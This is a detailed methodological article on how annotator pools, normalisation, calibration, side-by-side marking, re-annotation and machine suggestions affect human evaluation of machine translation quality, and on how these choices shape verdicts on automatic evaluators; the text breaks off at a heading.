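Annotator agreement for Egyptian Arabic is 0.96, which would be extraordinary for any translation task. Hala Almaghout, Christian Federmann and Qin Gao at Apple explain why in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian Arabic the task called for. Annotators followed instructions to mark each such translation as one long error and score it zero.

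Annotators can reach a high correlation just by agreeing on which translations deserve zero. Suppose two annotators give zero to the same 60% of translations and score the rest around 80, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Even if their scores for the remaining 40% were unrelated, the correlation over all translations would be 0.96. The annotators were evidently reliable at recognising the wrong kind of Arabic, but their correlation is almost no evidence of whether they could agree on which of two Egyptian translations was better.

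Microsoft's Japanese and Chinese pools are near the bottom of the table, although their members had some of the strongest qualifications. Their low correlations aren't good evidence that they worked badly. Most of the errors they marked were minor, which suggests that the translations were fairly close in quality. When translations differ little in quality, random differences between annotators make up more of the variation in scores and the correlation falls. These pools also had about 40 members each, so their figures average hundreds of pairs, while the Ukrainian figure of 0.64 comes from one pair, who might have similar taste.

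The organisers conclude that neither annotation speed nor the number of marked errors predicts agreement, but with only 12 language pairs, only a strong relationship would be detectable. Across the table, the correlation between errors per segment and agreement is 0.39, which could easily be due to chance. Without Egyptian Arabic, it rises to 0.63 and is just significant at the 5% level. Excluding a case after seeing the results is risky, but there is an independent reason to exclude this one. The remaining pattern would also be expected if pools that mark few errors give most translations similar scores.

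Annotation speed shows no such pattern. The two English–Ukrainian annotators spent 23 seconds on a typical segment, or 0.3 seconds per English word by the organisers' figures. People usually take about 0.25 seconds to read an English word (240 words a minute), which leaves hardly any time for the translation. The annotators may have saved time by not rereading a source they already knew from another system's translation. Still, their agreement was higher than in eight of the other pools in the table, all of which took longer. Two people who skim and give most translations a good score can agree well if a few translations are obviously bad.

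The share of errors marked as major hardly varied between the English–German pools, perhaps because annotators grade each error relative to the others, but it varied widely across languages. In the records, it was about 17% for Japanese, 35% for Icelandic, 54% for Bhojpuri and 86% for Maasai. Kanojia and colleagues report 49% for the whole 2026 campaign. Annotators must therefore respond at least partly to how bad the translations are, unless pools in different languages define "major" very differently.

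### Seventy language pairs through one vendor

Almaghout and colleagues removed one source of variation by using a single vendor for 70 language pairs. The vendor recruited and trained the annotators, managed the work and built the software. It followed Apple's guidelines, which were adapted from WMT's version of MQM. Annotators had to be fluent in the source language and native speakers of the target language. They marked errors in translations of web page passages, produced by people and by various machine translation systems. Most language pairs had 50 to 200 passages, which were typically about 140 words long. The vendor organised two rounds of annotation, and a different person marked each segment in the second round.

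Krippendorff's alpha for the MQM scores was below 0.667, the conventional minimum for drawing tentative conclusions, in nearly every language pair. The exceptions included Russian–English and Chinese–English, the latter from both simplified and traditional script. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, alpha was close to zero or negative, so the two rounds agreed no better than chance. In each case, a language model's scores matched one round much better than the other, so one round probably had a problem. Only three people worked on English–Thai, so one poor annotator could have lowered agreement considerably. Almaghout and colleagues concede that 0.667 may be unrealistic for a task this subjective.

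On average, annotators agreed notably less on the 32 language pairs without English than on the 38 with it. In 20 of the 32 pairs without English, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the annotators significantly better than they agreed with each other. The same was true in 5 of the 38 pairs with English.

Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to "low-resource" languages, meaning those with little text for training language models, and suggest that the annotators may have lacked expertise or training. But the 32 language pairs don't fit that label. They connect German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which all have plenty of text and many professional translators. The languages with fewer resources, such as Thai, Hindi and Ukrainian, appear only in pairs with English.

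There may be few people who work between languages such as Korean and Chinese, or Japanese and Portuguese, without going through English. Such a shortage would fit the suggestion about expertise, though it is less plausible for Spanish–Italian. The number of annotators is an unlikely explanation, because among pairs with 200 segments, those without English averaged 16 annotators and those with English averaged 14. In both groups, an annotator typically marked fewer than 30 segments, so few got much practice.

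When professional graders weren't available for a rare language pair, the vendor hired linguists. Almaghout and colleagues don't report the linguists' results separately, so nobody has yet used this natural experiment to compare the two groups.

The same analysis covers two sets of WMT data, so the human annotators in three campaigns can be compared. The figures are F1 scores between human annotators. In the first three rows, marks match if they share at least one character, and in the second and third they must also have the given severity.

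| | WMT 2023, MQM | Apple, MQM | WMT 2025, ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language pairs | 2 | 70 | 14 |
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Segments with no errors | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Google's annotators agreed most about where errors were, but they worked on only two language pairs, English–German and Chinese–English, both of which WMT had annotated for years. The table can't show whether they would have agreed as much on Apple's other 68 pairs.

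In both sets of WMT data, annotators agreed more on major errors than on minor ones, as one would hope, but Apple's annotators agreed more on minor errors. Major errors are rarer than minor ones in both Apple's data and the 2023 data, so the lower chance of two annotators marking the same major error by accident doesn't by itself explain the difference. The vendor's annotators seem to have either overlooked major errors or disagreed about which errors were major.

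The last row probably depends more on how often annotators leave a segment unmarked than on their skill. When passages are long and the protocol is detailed, at least one of two annotators will find something to mark in almost every translation, so they rarely agree that a translation has no errors. ESA annotators who mark fewer errors leave more segments unmarked, so they agree more often.

Agreement can also depend on the unit researchers use to calculate it, even when the language and annotators are the same. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), ten professional English–Korean translators used ESA under three conditions. When they judged whole documents, their alpha was the highest of the three if calculated per document and the lowest if calculated per segment. Comparing agreement between two languages therefore requires figures that use the same unit and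 the same statistic. The Pearson correlations published for WMT's 2025 campaign are not comparable with Apple's alphas because Pearson's correlation ignores a constant difference in strictness between two annotators, whereas alpha counts it as disagreement.

### Languages with few professional translators

For some languages, there may be no pool of professional translators with MQM experience. The usual response is to simplify the protocol. AfriMTE, a collection of human judgments for 13 African languages, used a simplified form of MQM designed for evaluators who weren't translation experts. These evaluators highlighted errors without working through MQM's full set of categories and scored the translations directly, much as ESA annotators do.

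Simpler instructions make more people eligible to annotate, but those people may still disagree. WMT's Maasai annotators used ESA, and their correlation was only 0.17. Almaghout and colleagues also found very low agreement on the Maasai scores and linked it to the shortage of resources for the language.

The Bhojpuri results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Bhojpuri is also a low-resource language, and its annotator pool, like the Maasai one, had four members supplied by the same vendor, yet its correlation was 0.85. One difference is translation quality. The best Maasai system averaged only 11.5 points out of 100, so all the systems the annotators compared were poor, while the best Bhojpuri system averaged 94.5. Weaker Bhojpuri systems must have scored much lower, given how many major errors the annotators marked, and a wide spread in quality makes it easy for annotators to agree.

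Error counts are also hard to interpret when translations are very poor. The Maasai annotators marked 1.4 errors per segment, about as many as the Japanese annotators, even though the best system for Japanese scored 91.4. A single mark can cover one wrong word or an entire unusable paragraph, so a low count can mean either that a translation is nearly perfect or that it is too poor to be worth marking in detail.

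A test on Kokborok, a language of north-eastern India, gives some evidence that training matters. Two trained evaluators reached a kappa of 0.67, while an untrained native speaker reached only 0.13. With 50 sentences, kappa would typically have a standard error of about 0.1, so the choice of sentences is unlikely to explain the gap. But only three people took part, so the choice of people could explain it. The untrained speaker might have misunderstood the task, preferred another dialect or had a bad day. The result is a reason to train native speakers before relying on them, but it does not show how much training would usually help.

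A campaign could test the effect of training by having several untrained speakers of one language mark the same 50 sentences, training half of them, and then giving everyone a new set. This would take each person only a few hours, so it should be feasible even for small languages with few translators to spare.

### Comparing a score in one language with a score in another

WMT's 2025 organisers warn against comparing scores between languages, because the systems, annotators and sometimes the source texts differ. Excluding Maasai, the best system for each language pair averaged between 82.0 points (Egyptian Arabic) and 94.5 (Bhojpuri). Given the organisers' warning, these scores are not sufficient evidence that machines translate better into Bhojpuri than into Japanese (91.4) or Italian (82.1).

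Error counts and scores can differ considerably between annotator pools even within one language. When Zouhar and colleagues reused English–Japanese texts from the 2025 campaign, annotators in their small run with standard ESA marked 2.8 errors per segment, compared with 1.2 in the official campaign. All of these annotators were professionals. In the larger run, with one translation on the screen, the best system averaged 80.4 points, compared with about 89 for the best system in the official campaign on the same three kinds of text (news, social media and video).

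That gap of nearly nine points can't be attributed to the annotator pools alone, because Zouhar and colleagues had also rewritten the descriptions on the scale and the sample of texts was smaller. But it arose within a single language, and the range across the 13 language pairs other than Maasai is only 12.5 points. A difference between two languages could easily reflect who gave the scores and how the scale was worded.

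Error counts are also hard to compare across campaigns, because segments have become much longer. The English source segments in 2025 averaged about 111 words, compared with 18 in the English–German experiments on the 2023 data. The Icelandic annotators marked more errors per segment than Google's original MQM pool (4.9 compared with 3.37), but far fewer per 100 words (roughly 4 compared with roughly 19). Dividing by length corrects the most obvious distortion, but not differences in protocol, annotator strictness or system quality.

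The 2026 data offer a better way to compare languages. Kanojia and colleagues had entered a set of machine-made reference translations in the campaign, and wanted to know in which languages these were weakest. They compared their score with the average of six strong systems on the same segments in the same language:

| | Score of the reference translations | Gap to six strong systems |
|---|---|---|
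| English–German | 59.7 | −9.3 |
| English–Russian | 72.4 | −9.2 |
| English–Japanese | 79.0 | −9.5 |
| English–Armenian | 81.0 | −1.2 |

The German translations had the lowest raw scores of the 16 language pairs in the analysis, nearly 20 points below the Japanese ones. Relative to the other systems in each language, the German and Japanese translations were about equally weak, so the strong systems must also have scored low in German, either because the annotators were strict or because the segments were hard. Kanojia and colleagues point out that the language pairs differed in their mix of texts and in how much of each WMT had annotated.

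Comparing scores within a pool removes any constant difference in strictness between pools. Different annotators often scored the two translations being compared, so Kanojia and colleagues also checked whether this affected the results. Their reference translations trailed a human translator's by 6.4 points when the same annotator scored both, and by 5.3 points when different annotators did. The results therefore don't seem to depend much on which annotator in a pool scored which translation.

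The sizes of gaps still can't be compared directly across pools, because some pools, like the crowd workers of 2021, use less of the scale than others. A gap of nine points from a pool that uses the whole scale may represent a smaller difference in quality than a gap of five from a pool that scores almost everything between 80 and 95. The method of averaging also affects the size of the gap. For English–Korean, the reference translations were 11.1 points behind when Kanojia and colleagues averaged over segments and 26.5 behind when they averaged within documents first, because the second method gave spoken texts much more weight.

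Across languages, the order of the systems is safer to compare than their scores or the gaps between them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 language pairs. That result requires only that each pool could tell which systems were better in its own language, even if a Bhojpuri annotator's 90 doesn't mean the same as an Estonian annotator's.

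Results that count ties are more sensitive to the choice of annotators. The same paper reports that human translations were in the top significance cluster for only six of 15 language pairs. Lenient or inconsistent pools leave more systems tied, which makes it easier for a human translation to share first place. Some of the difference between those six pairs and the other nine may therefore come from the annotators, even if the human translators were equally good in all of them.

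## Trials of training, calibration and other ways to make annotators comparable

To make annotators judge more alike, researchers can control which translations each annotator gets, what appears on the screen and how much guidance comes first, and they can rescale the scores afterwards. They usually count a remedy as a success if annotators agree more, or if a repeated evaluation gives the same ranking. Neither result shows that the judgments are right, since annotators who overlook the same errors also agree. Testing whether annotators catch planted errors or reject planted false ones gives stronger evidence. Only two of the trials below did this, and in both of them annotators revised existing marks.

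### Rescaling each annotator's scores

The cheapest remedy needs no new annotation. From 2017, WMT ranked systems by z-scores, which replace each score with its distance from the annotator's own average:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{annotator's mean}}{\text{annotator's standard deviation}}$$

If a lenient annotator averages 80 and a harsh one 60, both with a standard deviation of 10, the lenient annotator's 90 and the harsh annotator's 70 both become 1. This is fair if the two judged the same translations, or similar mixtures of good and bad ones. But suppose that two equally strict annotators judge different systems:

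| | Annotator who sees only a good system | Annotator who sees only a poor system |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 80, 90, 100 | 30, 40, 50 |
| Mean | 90 | 40 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10 |
| z-scores | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

Both systems now average zero, so a real difference of 50 points has disappeared. The poor system's best translation (raw score 50) now ranks above the good system's typical one (raw score 90).

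Milder imbalances matter too. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) illustrates this with sets of four scores. A raw score of 50 is standardized to 0 if the annotator's other scores are 25, 50 and 75, to 0.39 if they are 0, 25 and 75, and to −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100. One very bad translation in a batch can therefore raise the standardized scores of others.

To see whether this happens in practice, Knowles recalculated WMT's rankings from 2018 to 2020 after deleting some of the translations. If z-scores removed only differences in strictness, the remaining systems should stay in the same order. The table gives the number of rankings in which they did not:

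| Deleted | Annotators saw single sentences (21 rankings) | Annotators saw documents (25 rankings) |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 | 18 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 | 18 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 | 17 |

When annotators judged single sentences, almost every batch of 100 contained output from every system. Whole documents take up more of a batch, so each batch could cover only some of the systems, and a system's z-score depended on which others shared its batches. One of WMT's two annotation tools also recorded the batch but not the annotator, so WMT rescaled each batch separately even when one person had done several.

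Knowles counted any change, and most were small, often two neighbours swapping places. But some affected conclusions that WMT would have called statistically significant. In the 2020 English–German data, Knowles left the raw scores of two systems, AFRL and PROMT_NMT, unchanged and lowered only those of the human translations. Dividing these by 1.5 made AFRL significantly better than PROMT_NMT, and dividing them by 2 made AFRL significantly worse.

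Rescaling also can't help when annotators disagree about which translations are better. In 2022, WMT had all its annotators for six language pairs score a shared set of about 100 segments, and Knowles and Lo compared the results. The median Spearman correlation between two annotators ranged from 0.14 for English–Chinese to 0.48 for English–Czech. Normalisation would leave these correlations the same, because subtracting one number from all of an annotator's scores and dividing by another doesn't change their order.

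The annotators also used the slider in very different ways. One English–Japanese annotator never went below 52. Another put nearly every score close to one of three marks on the scale. The most extreme annotator scored all 100 segments between 83 and 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. A one-point difference between these scores becomes 1.3 on the z-scale, and it can be as little as six pixels of mouse movement. An annotator whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 would need a difference of about 26 points to get the same result. Normalisation therefore gives the first annotator's tiny differences as much weight as the second's large ones, whether or not the tiny differences are meaningful.

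Knowles and Lo suggest calculating each annotator's mean and standard deviation from the shared segments only. This would have shown that the two annotators in the first table were equally strict, and the 50-point gap would have remained. The proportion of each annotator's work taken up by the shared segments depends on how many others they score. The median English–Japanese annotator scored 800 other segments, so the shared set was 11% of the total. For English–Chinese, the median was 3,600 and the shared set was under 3%.

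The method assumes that annotators keep to the standard they showed on the shared set. Knowles and Lo judged by eye that most did use the scale in much the same way later on. However, what annotators have just read affects their scores. WMT checked attention by damaging some segments of a document and showing annotators both the damaged and the intact version. After seeing a damaged segment, annotators scored the undamaged ones that followed 1.9 points lower on average than the same segments in the intact document. The shift is small but awkward, because the check was changing the scores it was meant to protect.

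### Calibrating across languages

WMT's shared segments can align annotators within a language pair, but an English–Czech and an English–Japanese annotator have no translations in common. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), Licht, Gao and colleagues therefore built a calibration set in English, the one language all their evaluators could read. It contains 1,000 sentence pairs, each with a machine translation and a human translation of the same source. They chose pairs that covered the whole range of quality and on which earlier evaluators had agreed, so every pair had a consensus score.

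The evaluators were professional translators with at least three years' experience, working between English and one of 14 other languages. They scored the calibration set and about 1,000 translations in each direction, using the XSTS (cross-lingual semantic textual similarity) protocol. Under XSTS, evaluators rate how closely two texts match in meaning, from 1 (unrelated, or sharing few details) to 5 (equivalent in meaning and style), and ignore clumsy grammar.

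For each calibration pair, Licht and colleagues took the median score from the evaluators for one language, and then averaged these medians over the set. They shifted all the scores for that language by the difference from the consensus:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} + (\text{consensus} - \text{pool's score on the calibration set})$$

If the consensus is 3.0 and a pool averages 3.2, every score from that pool drops by 0.2. The effect on translations into English was sometimes large:

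| Translated from | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 | 4.64 |
| Slovenian | 4.88 | 4.47 |
| Portuguese | 4.61 | 4.65 |
| Bulgarian | 3.70 | 4.19 |

The Slovenian pool lost 0.41 points and the Bulgarian pool gained 0.49. The two pools therefore scored the same English sentences 0.9 points apart on a five-point scale, although both consisted of experienced translators who had gone through the same training. The raw scores put Slovenian 1.18 points ahead of Bulgarian, and about three-quarters of that gap came from the evaluators.

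It is harder to show that the adjusted scores are closer to the truth. Licht and colleagues say they had no correct scores to compare them with, so they used two indirect checks. Portuguese moved above Hindi and Arabic, as they expected from its closeness to English and the amount of training data. The correlation with a variant of BLEU, an automatic metric, also rose from 0.797 to 0.854 across both translation directions. BLEU is a poor measure of single systems, but its scores were more comparable across languages than usual because all the translations into English had the same English reference texts.

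Licht and colleagues also tried adjusting each pool so that human translations always averaged 4.687. This assumes that human translators are equally good in every language, and it raised the correlation less, to 0.834. Using both anchors gave a correlation of 0.839 but pushed the Georgian–English score down to 0.90, below the lowest score an evaluator could give.

Even the simple shift relies on the untested assumption that evaluators are as strict or lenient when comparing, for example, an Amharic sentence with an English one as they are when comparing two English sentences. People had also already agreed on the calibration pairs, so the pairs may reveal little about how a pool treats doubtful cases. The method is still the best available way to compare languages, and *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project to build translation systems for some 200 languages, adopted both XSTS and a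 calibration set of 1,000 items.

The same research shows a risk in choosing protocols by agreement. In a separate study of six languages, Licht and colleagues compared several protocols for evaluating translations into English. Evaluators agreed most (an average kappa of 0.54) when they compared the machine translation with an English reference. Average kappa was 0.43 with XSTS and 0.34 with a five-point version of direct assessment. But evaluators using the English-only comparison had great difficulty telling human translations from those of the better machine system, while evaluators using the other two protocols could tell them apart.

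### Giving one annotator every version of a text

Dividing work more fairly among annotators can prevent many of the problems that normalisation tries to correct. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Parker Riley and colleagues at Google tested several ways of dividing it. They collected MQM marks on 181 documents, translated by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. For each document, three professional annotators marked every system's translation, drawn from a pool of seven people for German and six for Chinese. This let the researchers simulate many smaller evaluations by choosing one of the three annotators for each translation.

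They compared three ways of assigning outputs to annotators. With no rule, one system's output might go mostly to a lenient annotator. A balanced rule gave each annotator equal amounts of output from every system, but not necessarily for the same documents. The strictest rule gave one annotator every system's version of a document, so that someone who disliked informal news headlines, for example, would penalise every system that used them.

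The measure of success, stable ranking probability, is the chance that every significant difference in one simulated evaluation points the same way in another, so a single reversal counts as a failure. If an evaluation found 80 significant differences and each had an independent 99% chance of pointing the same way next time, all 80 would do so in only 45% of repeats. Giving one annotator every version of a document roughly doubled this probability for the English–German ranking compared with having no rule. The balanced rule also helped a lot, but generally less.

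Riley and colleagues found that z-scores also helped, mostly when the work was badly divided. This seems to contradict Knowles, but the annotators in these simulations did far more work than a WMT batch contained. With no rule for dividing the work, an English–German annotator in a full-sized simulation would get nearly 400 translated documents. That was enough for a fairly even mixture of systems, so the annotator's mean score mostly reflected their strictness.

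They also tried giving more weight to annotators who marked more errors, on the theory that trained annotators rarely mark false errors but often miss real ones. This made little difference to stability. The theory might still be right, since annotators who find more errors may still rank the systems the same way.

For a fixed budget, annotating twice as many documents once each gave a more stable ranking than annotating each document twice. But single annotation leaves no overlapping judgments, so the organiser can't measure agreement and won't notice an annotator who has misunderstood the task.

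The English–German ranking was most stable when everyone did an equal share of the work, but the English–Chinese ranking was most stable when a few people did most of it. Riley and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to an unusual pattern in that pool, whose members agreed well about the systems overall (a Kendall correlation of 0.85) but poorly about single documents (0.29). They still recommend equal shares and clearer guidelines. A single annotator with a consistent bias would produce a very repeatable ranking, so a more stable ranking could be further from the true one, as they acknowledge.

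The simulated repeats were also an easier test than a real repeat would be. Each drew on the same three annotators per document, so two simulated evaluations of the same documents would share about a third of their marks. An evaluation by a new vendor's annotators would share none, and these simulations can't measure how often it would produce the same ranking.

Knowles and Lo reject this way of assigning work because rereading the same text is tiring, especially when the systems produce nearly identical translations. Neither study measured fatigue, but Google's professionals read up to 15 versions of each document and the ranking still became more stable, so any harm from fatigue was smaller than the benefit.

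### Marking two translations side by side

An annotator who judges every version of a text one at a time can still mark an error in one version and overlook it in another. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing two translations together prevents this. The study used news texts from WMT's 2023 campaign and five pairs of similarly good systems for each of two language pairs. Three professional annotators marked errors in every translation with ordinary MQM and again with MQM side by side. They also chose the better of the two translations without marking errors.

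In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha for judgments of which of two translations is better. Consistency is how often an annotator marked the same span in both translations when both contained the same error.

| | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Agreement, MQM side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Agreement, choosing the better one only | 0.238 | 0.240 |
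| Consistency, one translation at a time | 26.8% | 45.1% |
| Consistency, side by side, same screen | 67.5% | 78.7% |
| Consistency, side by side, different screens | 46.9% | 63.5% |

Consistency rose far more than agreement. The first row for consistency is alarming in itself, because professionals who saw the same mistake in two Chinese–English translations treated it differently about three times out of four.

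Only part of the rise came from the shared screen. Google had collected the ordinary MQM marks in 2023 for another purpose, and collected the side-by-side marks a year later, when the annotators had more practice and had already seen the translations. That may be why consistency also improved for translations that were never shown together. The last two rows both come from the later round, so the difference between them is a better estimate of the shared screen's effect. It is 21 percentage points for Chinese–English and 15 for English–German. The choice of systems can't explain this difference, because the same pairs had shown no such advantage with ordinary MQM.

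With side-by-side marking, the total number of errors marked for Chinese–English fell from 13,275 to 9,779, while major errors rose from 2,730 to 3,502. When major errors are weighted 5 to 1, the total penalty is almost unchanged, at about 24,200 points before and 23,800 after. Someone who looked only at the total error counts would think the translations had improved by about a quarter. Annotators had earlier filed some of the new major errors under terminology or style, but when Song and colleagues reviewed 50 segments from one system, they found many accuracy errors that had gone unmarked the first time. This finding is some evidence that side-by-side marking made judgments better as well as more uniform.

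The order of the systems hardly changed, but some conclusions about significance did. For English–German, the human translation was significantly better than GPT-4's with ordinary MQM (p = 0.037) and when annotators only chose the better translation (p = 0.027), but not with side-by-side MQM (p = 0.412).

Marking errors in two translations side by side took about 20% longer per translation than ordinary MQM, while just choosing the better translation took about 60% less time. The simple choice may be worth using when only a ranking is needed, although it produced more ties and doesn't show developers which errors to fix.

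Song and colleagues left out one Chinese–English annotator who had marked far more errors than the others, which reduced the data from 377 segments to 220. Excluding outliers is a common way to raise agreement, but agreement figures don't show whether an outlier is careless or unusually thorough. In a pool that misses many errors, the most thorough annotator will look like the outlier.

### Revising existing marks

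Annotators can also get a second chance to find what they missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley and another team at Google gave professional annotators translations with errors already marked, and let them change, delete or add marks. The marks came from the annotator's own first attempt, from a colleague or from one of two automatic systems, and nobody told the annotators which. This is what happened to every 100 existing marks:

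| | Own marks | A colleague's | A machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese–English** | | | |
| Kept unchanged | 81 | 62 | 48 |
| Changed | 8 | 13 | 23 |
| Deleted | 11 | 25 | 29 |
| New marks added | 30 | 59 | 174 |
| **English–German** | | | |
| Kept unchanged | 83 | 67 | 48 |
| Changed | 6 | 12 | 28 |
| Deleted | 10 | 21 | 25 |
| New marks added | 41 | 55 | 202 |

Annotators trusted their own marks most and the machine's least, without knowing who had made them. In every case they added more marks than they deleted, which suggests that missed errors are a bigger problem in a first pass than false alarms.

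Two people who revise the same marks will agree more simply because they started with the same marks. Riley and colleagues avoided this by comparing groups with no members in common. They compared marks that one annotator had made and then revised with marks that a second annotator had revised after a third made them. Agreement on the marked text (character-level F1) was 0.306 for Chinese–English when two people worked from scratch and 0.359 after both sides had revised. For English–German, it rose from 0.324 to 0.394. Agreement on which of two translations of a segment was better, or whether they were equal, also rose, from 52.6% to 56.6% for Chinese–English and from 57.2% to 65.9% for English–German.

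Some of the rise in F1 is expected because revision left about a third more English–German marks, and more marks overlap more by chance. But if the original marks covered a tenth of the text, random placement would add only about 0.03, less than half of the observed rise. The rest probably reflects errors that both sides eventually noticed. A second pass also adds annotation costs, so it suits a small, carefully made test set better than a large campaign.

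Annotators may simply accept whatever marks they are shown. To test this, Riley and colleagues added false errors to the real marks in one document per language pair. They picked one or two words that none of the three original annotators had marked, labelled them as a major error and assigned a random category. Annotators deleted 82.3% of these false errors in Chinese–English and 70.8% in English–German, a much higher share than they deleted of a colleague's genuine marks. But they left 12.8% and 24.8% unchanged, and one English–German annotator left 78.8% unchanged.

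The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, so a few annotators account for much of the problem. An organiser could identify them with a test like this one before the real work. But the false errors in this test were random categories assigned to harmless words, which are about as easy to reject as false errors can be. Annotators would presumably keep more false marks if they looked plausible, as a colleague's or a language model's mistakes usually do.

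### Suggestions from a machine

Marks made by a machine cost almost nothing, so they are the most attractive starting point for annotators, but also the riskiest. Google's annotators took 12% less time to revise machine marks than to annotate from scratch for Chinese–English, and 2% less for English–German. The revised marks also agreed better than from-scratch marks with those that people had made and then revised without a machine's help.

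In the experiment with GPT-4's suggestions, where translators using ESA marked 1.63 errors per segment compared with 0.45 for an unassisted pool, Zouhar and colleagues saved a similar amount of time per segment (52 seconds compared with 58). But their translators treated the suggestions very differently from Google's. Both studies used English–German translations from WMT's 2023 campaign, so it is possible to make a rough comparison of how many marks annotators ended up with for every 100 that the machine had made:

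| | Working from scratch | Revising the machine's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Google's MQM annotators | 270 | 277 |
| Zouhar and colleagues' ESA annotators | 30 | 108 |

The machine's suggestions hardly affected the final count in a pool that already marked many errors, but in the ESA experiment the final count was close to the machine's. Giving two pools the same suggestions might therefore narrow the gap between their error counts, here from ninefold to less than threefold, but mainly because the low-marking pool would accept the machine's suggestions. The exact ratios mean little, since the studies used partly different machines and texts, and different people did the two kinds of ESA.

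Zouhar and colleagues ran the assisted version twice with different translators and found much higher agreement than with ordinary ESA. They attribute the higher agreement on penalties calculated from the marks to bias. Two people who leave the same suggestions in place agree whether or not the suggestions are right, so the rise in agreement is weak evidence of quality, unlike the rise between Google's separate groups.

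Their test with planted errors is more informative. They again used random words, and made sure that the machine didn't flag them:

| | Ordinary ESA | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version got more marks | 54% | 61% |
| Damaged version got a lower score | 86% | 76% |

Annotators with suggestions were more likely than those without to mark an error that the machine had missed, so they weren't just confirming its marks. But their scores separated damaged from intact translations less often. Since ESA ranks systems by these scores, the suggestions may have improved the error marking that matters to developers while slightly harming the ranking. The two groups were different people, which could also explain both differences.

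Zouhar and colleagues report other evidence against blind acceptance. Translators made as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning. They also accepted 84% of suggestions in the document just before a planted error but 73% in the one just after, perhaps because seeing an obvious error had made them more careful.

When the machine marked nothing in a segment, the translators usually added nothing. Zouhar and colleagues take this as confirmation that the machine finds most errors, but it could equally mean that the translators relied on it. Google's original MQM annotators had marked more than twice as many errors as GPT-4, so by that standard the machine must have missed many. The proposal to skip segments in which the machine finds no errors could save up to 24% of the budget, but nobody would then check those segments for errors it had missed. Skipping them may be safe for ranking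 systems, since Zouhar and colleagues found that the results were almost identical, but not for finding errors.

Google's false marks show whether annotators reject errors that a machine has wrongly marked, but nobody has run that test on this pool. The planted damage shows only whether translators notice errors the machine missed, and a pool could do well at one task and badly at the other.

### Training in the protocol alone

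Research papers recommend training more readily than any other remedy, but it has the least direct evidence. A search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no trial in translation that varied protocol training while holding the annotators' other qualifications constant. Older work and translation studies journals may contain one.

The existing comparisons don't isolate the effect of training. The pools that Popov and colleagues compared differed in selection and time as well as training, and the revised ESA combined its tutorial with other changes. In *Beyond Prompts*, the experts and the in-house annotators had the same training.

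These studies do show how much disagreement remains after training. After a calibration session, Yandex's experts still missed more than half of the errors their colleagues marked. Google's annotators regularly mark errors using MQM, yet Riley and colleagues noticed that they often disagreed on whether an error was minor or major. The translators in the XSTS study had all completed training, but the Slovenian and Bulgarian pools ended up 0.9 points apart.

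Better instructions should reduce some disagreement. WMT did not tell its 2022 annotators whether to use the points between the seven marks on the slider. Some did and others kept to the marks, and Knowles and Lo consider both approaches reasonable. They suggest telling annotators which is right, or showing them scored examples and pairs of translations that deserve different scores, techniques they take from research on training people to recognise machine-written text. Adding a sentence of instruction is easy, so it would be sensible to try that before any statistical correction.

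The trial suggested for small languages, in which half of a group learns the protocol, would also work with translation students, as long as they are randomly assigned to the two halves and the other half spends the same time on ordinary translation exercises. The texts should contain planted errors of meaning and style, and some unusual but correct phrasing that a careless annotator might mark as wrong. Agreement alone would be a poor measure of success, because a course that taught every student to ignore awkward style would also raise it.

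## How the choice of annotators changes the verdict on automatic evaluators

Developers also use human judgments to test automatic evaluators, the programs that grade translations without a person. Some are metrics, which output a score, and others are language models that follow instructions much like those for MQM or ESA annotators. Developers compare the program's output with one set of human judgments, and often compare a second set of human judgments with the first in the same way. If the program matches the first set as well as the second set does, they may call it "human-level". Both comparisons depend on the annotator pool.

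Suppose a translation has 4 real errors per segment, and an evaluator makes 3 marks, of which 2.4 are real errors and 0.6 are false alarms. The strict pool imagined earlier finds 80% of the real errors and the lenient pool finds 15%. If the evaluator and the pools miss errors independently, the same 3 marks get these results:

| Answer key | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real errors | 80% | 60% | 0.69 |
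| Strict pool's marks | 64% | 60% | 0.62 |
| Lenient pool's marks | 12% | 60% | 0.20 |

When the lenient pool's annotations are used as the answer key, 2.64 of the 3 marks count as false alarms, although 2.04 of those are real errors. Precision falls sharply, but recall stays the same.

A noisy pool causes a different problem by setting a low human benchmark. Suppose that annotators' scores are the true quality plus independent random error, and that two annotators' scores correlate at $r$. Each annotator then correlates with the true quality at $\sqrt{r}$, and a program that correlates with the true quality at $q$ will correlate with an annotator at $q\sqrt{r}$. The program agrees with one annotator as well as another annotator does when $q\sqrt{r} = r$, which means $q = \sqrt{r}$. If the annotators correlate at 0.64, the program needs a correlation of 0.8 with the true quality. If they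 correlate at 0.16, it needs only 0.4, so it can be as good as one of these annotators and still be a poor measure of quality.

### Metrics against WMT's scores

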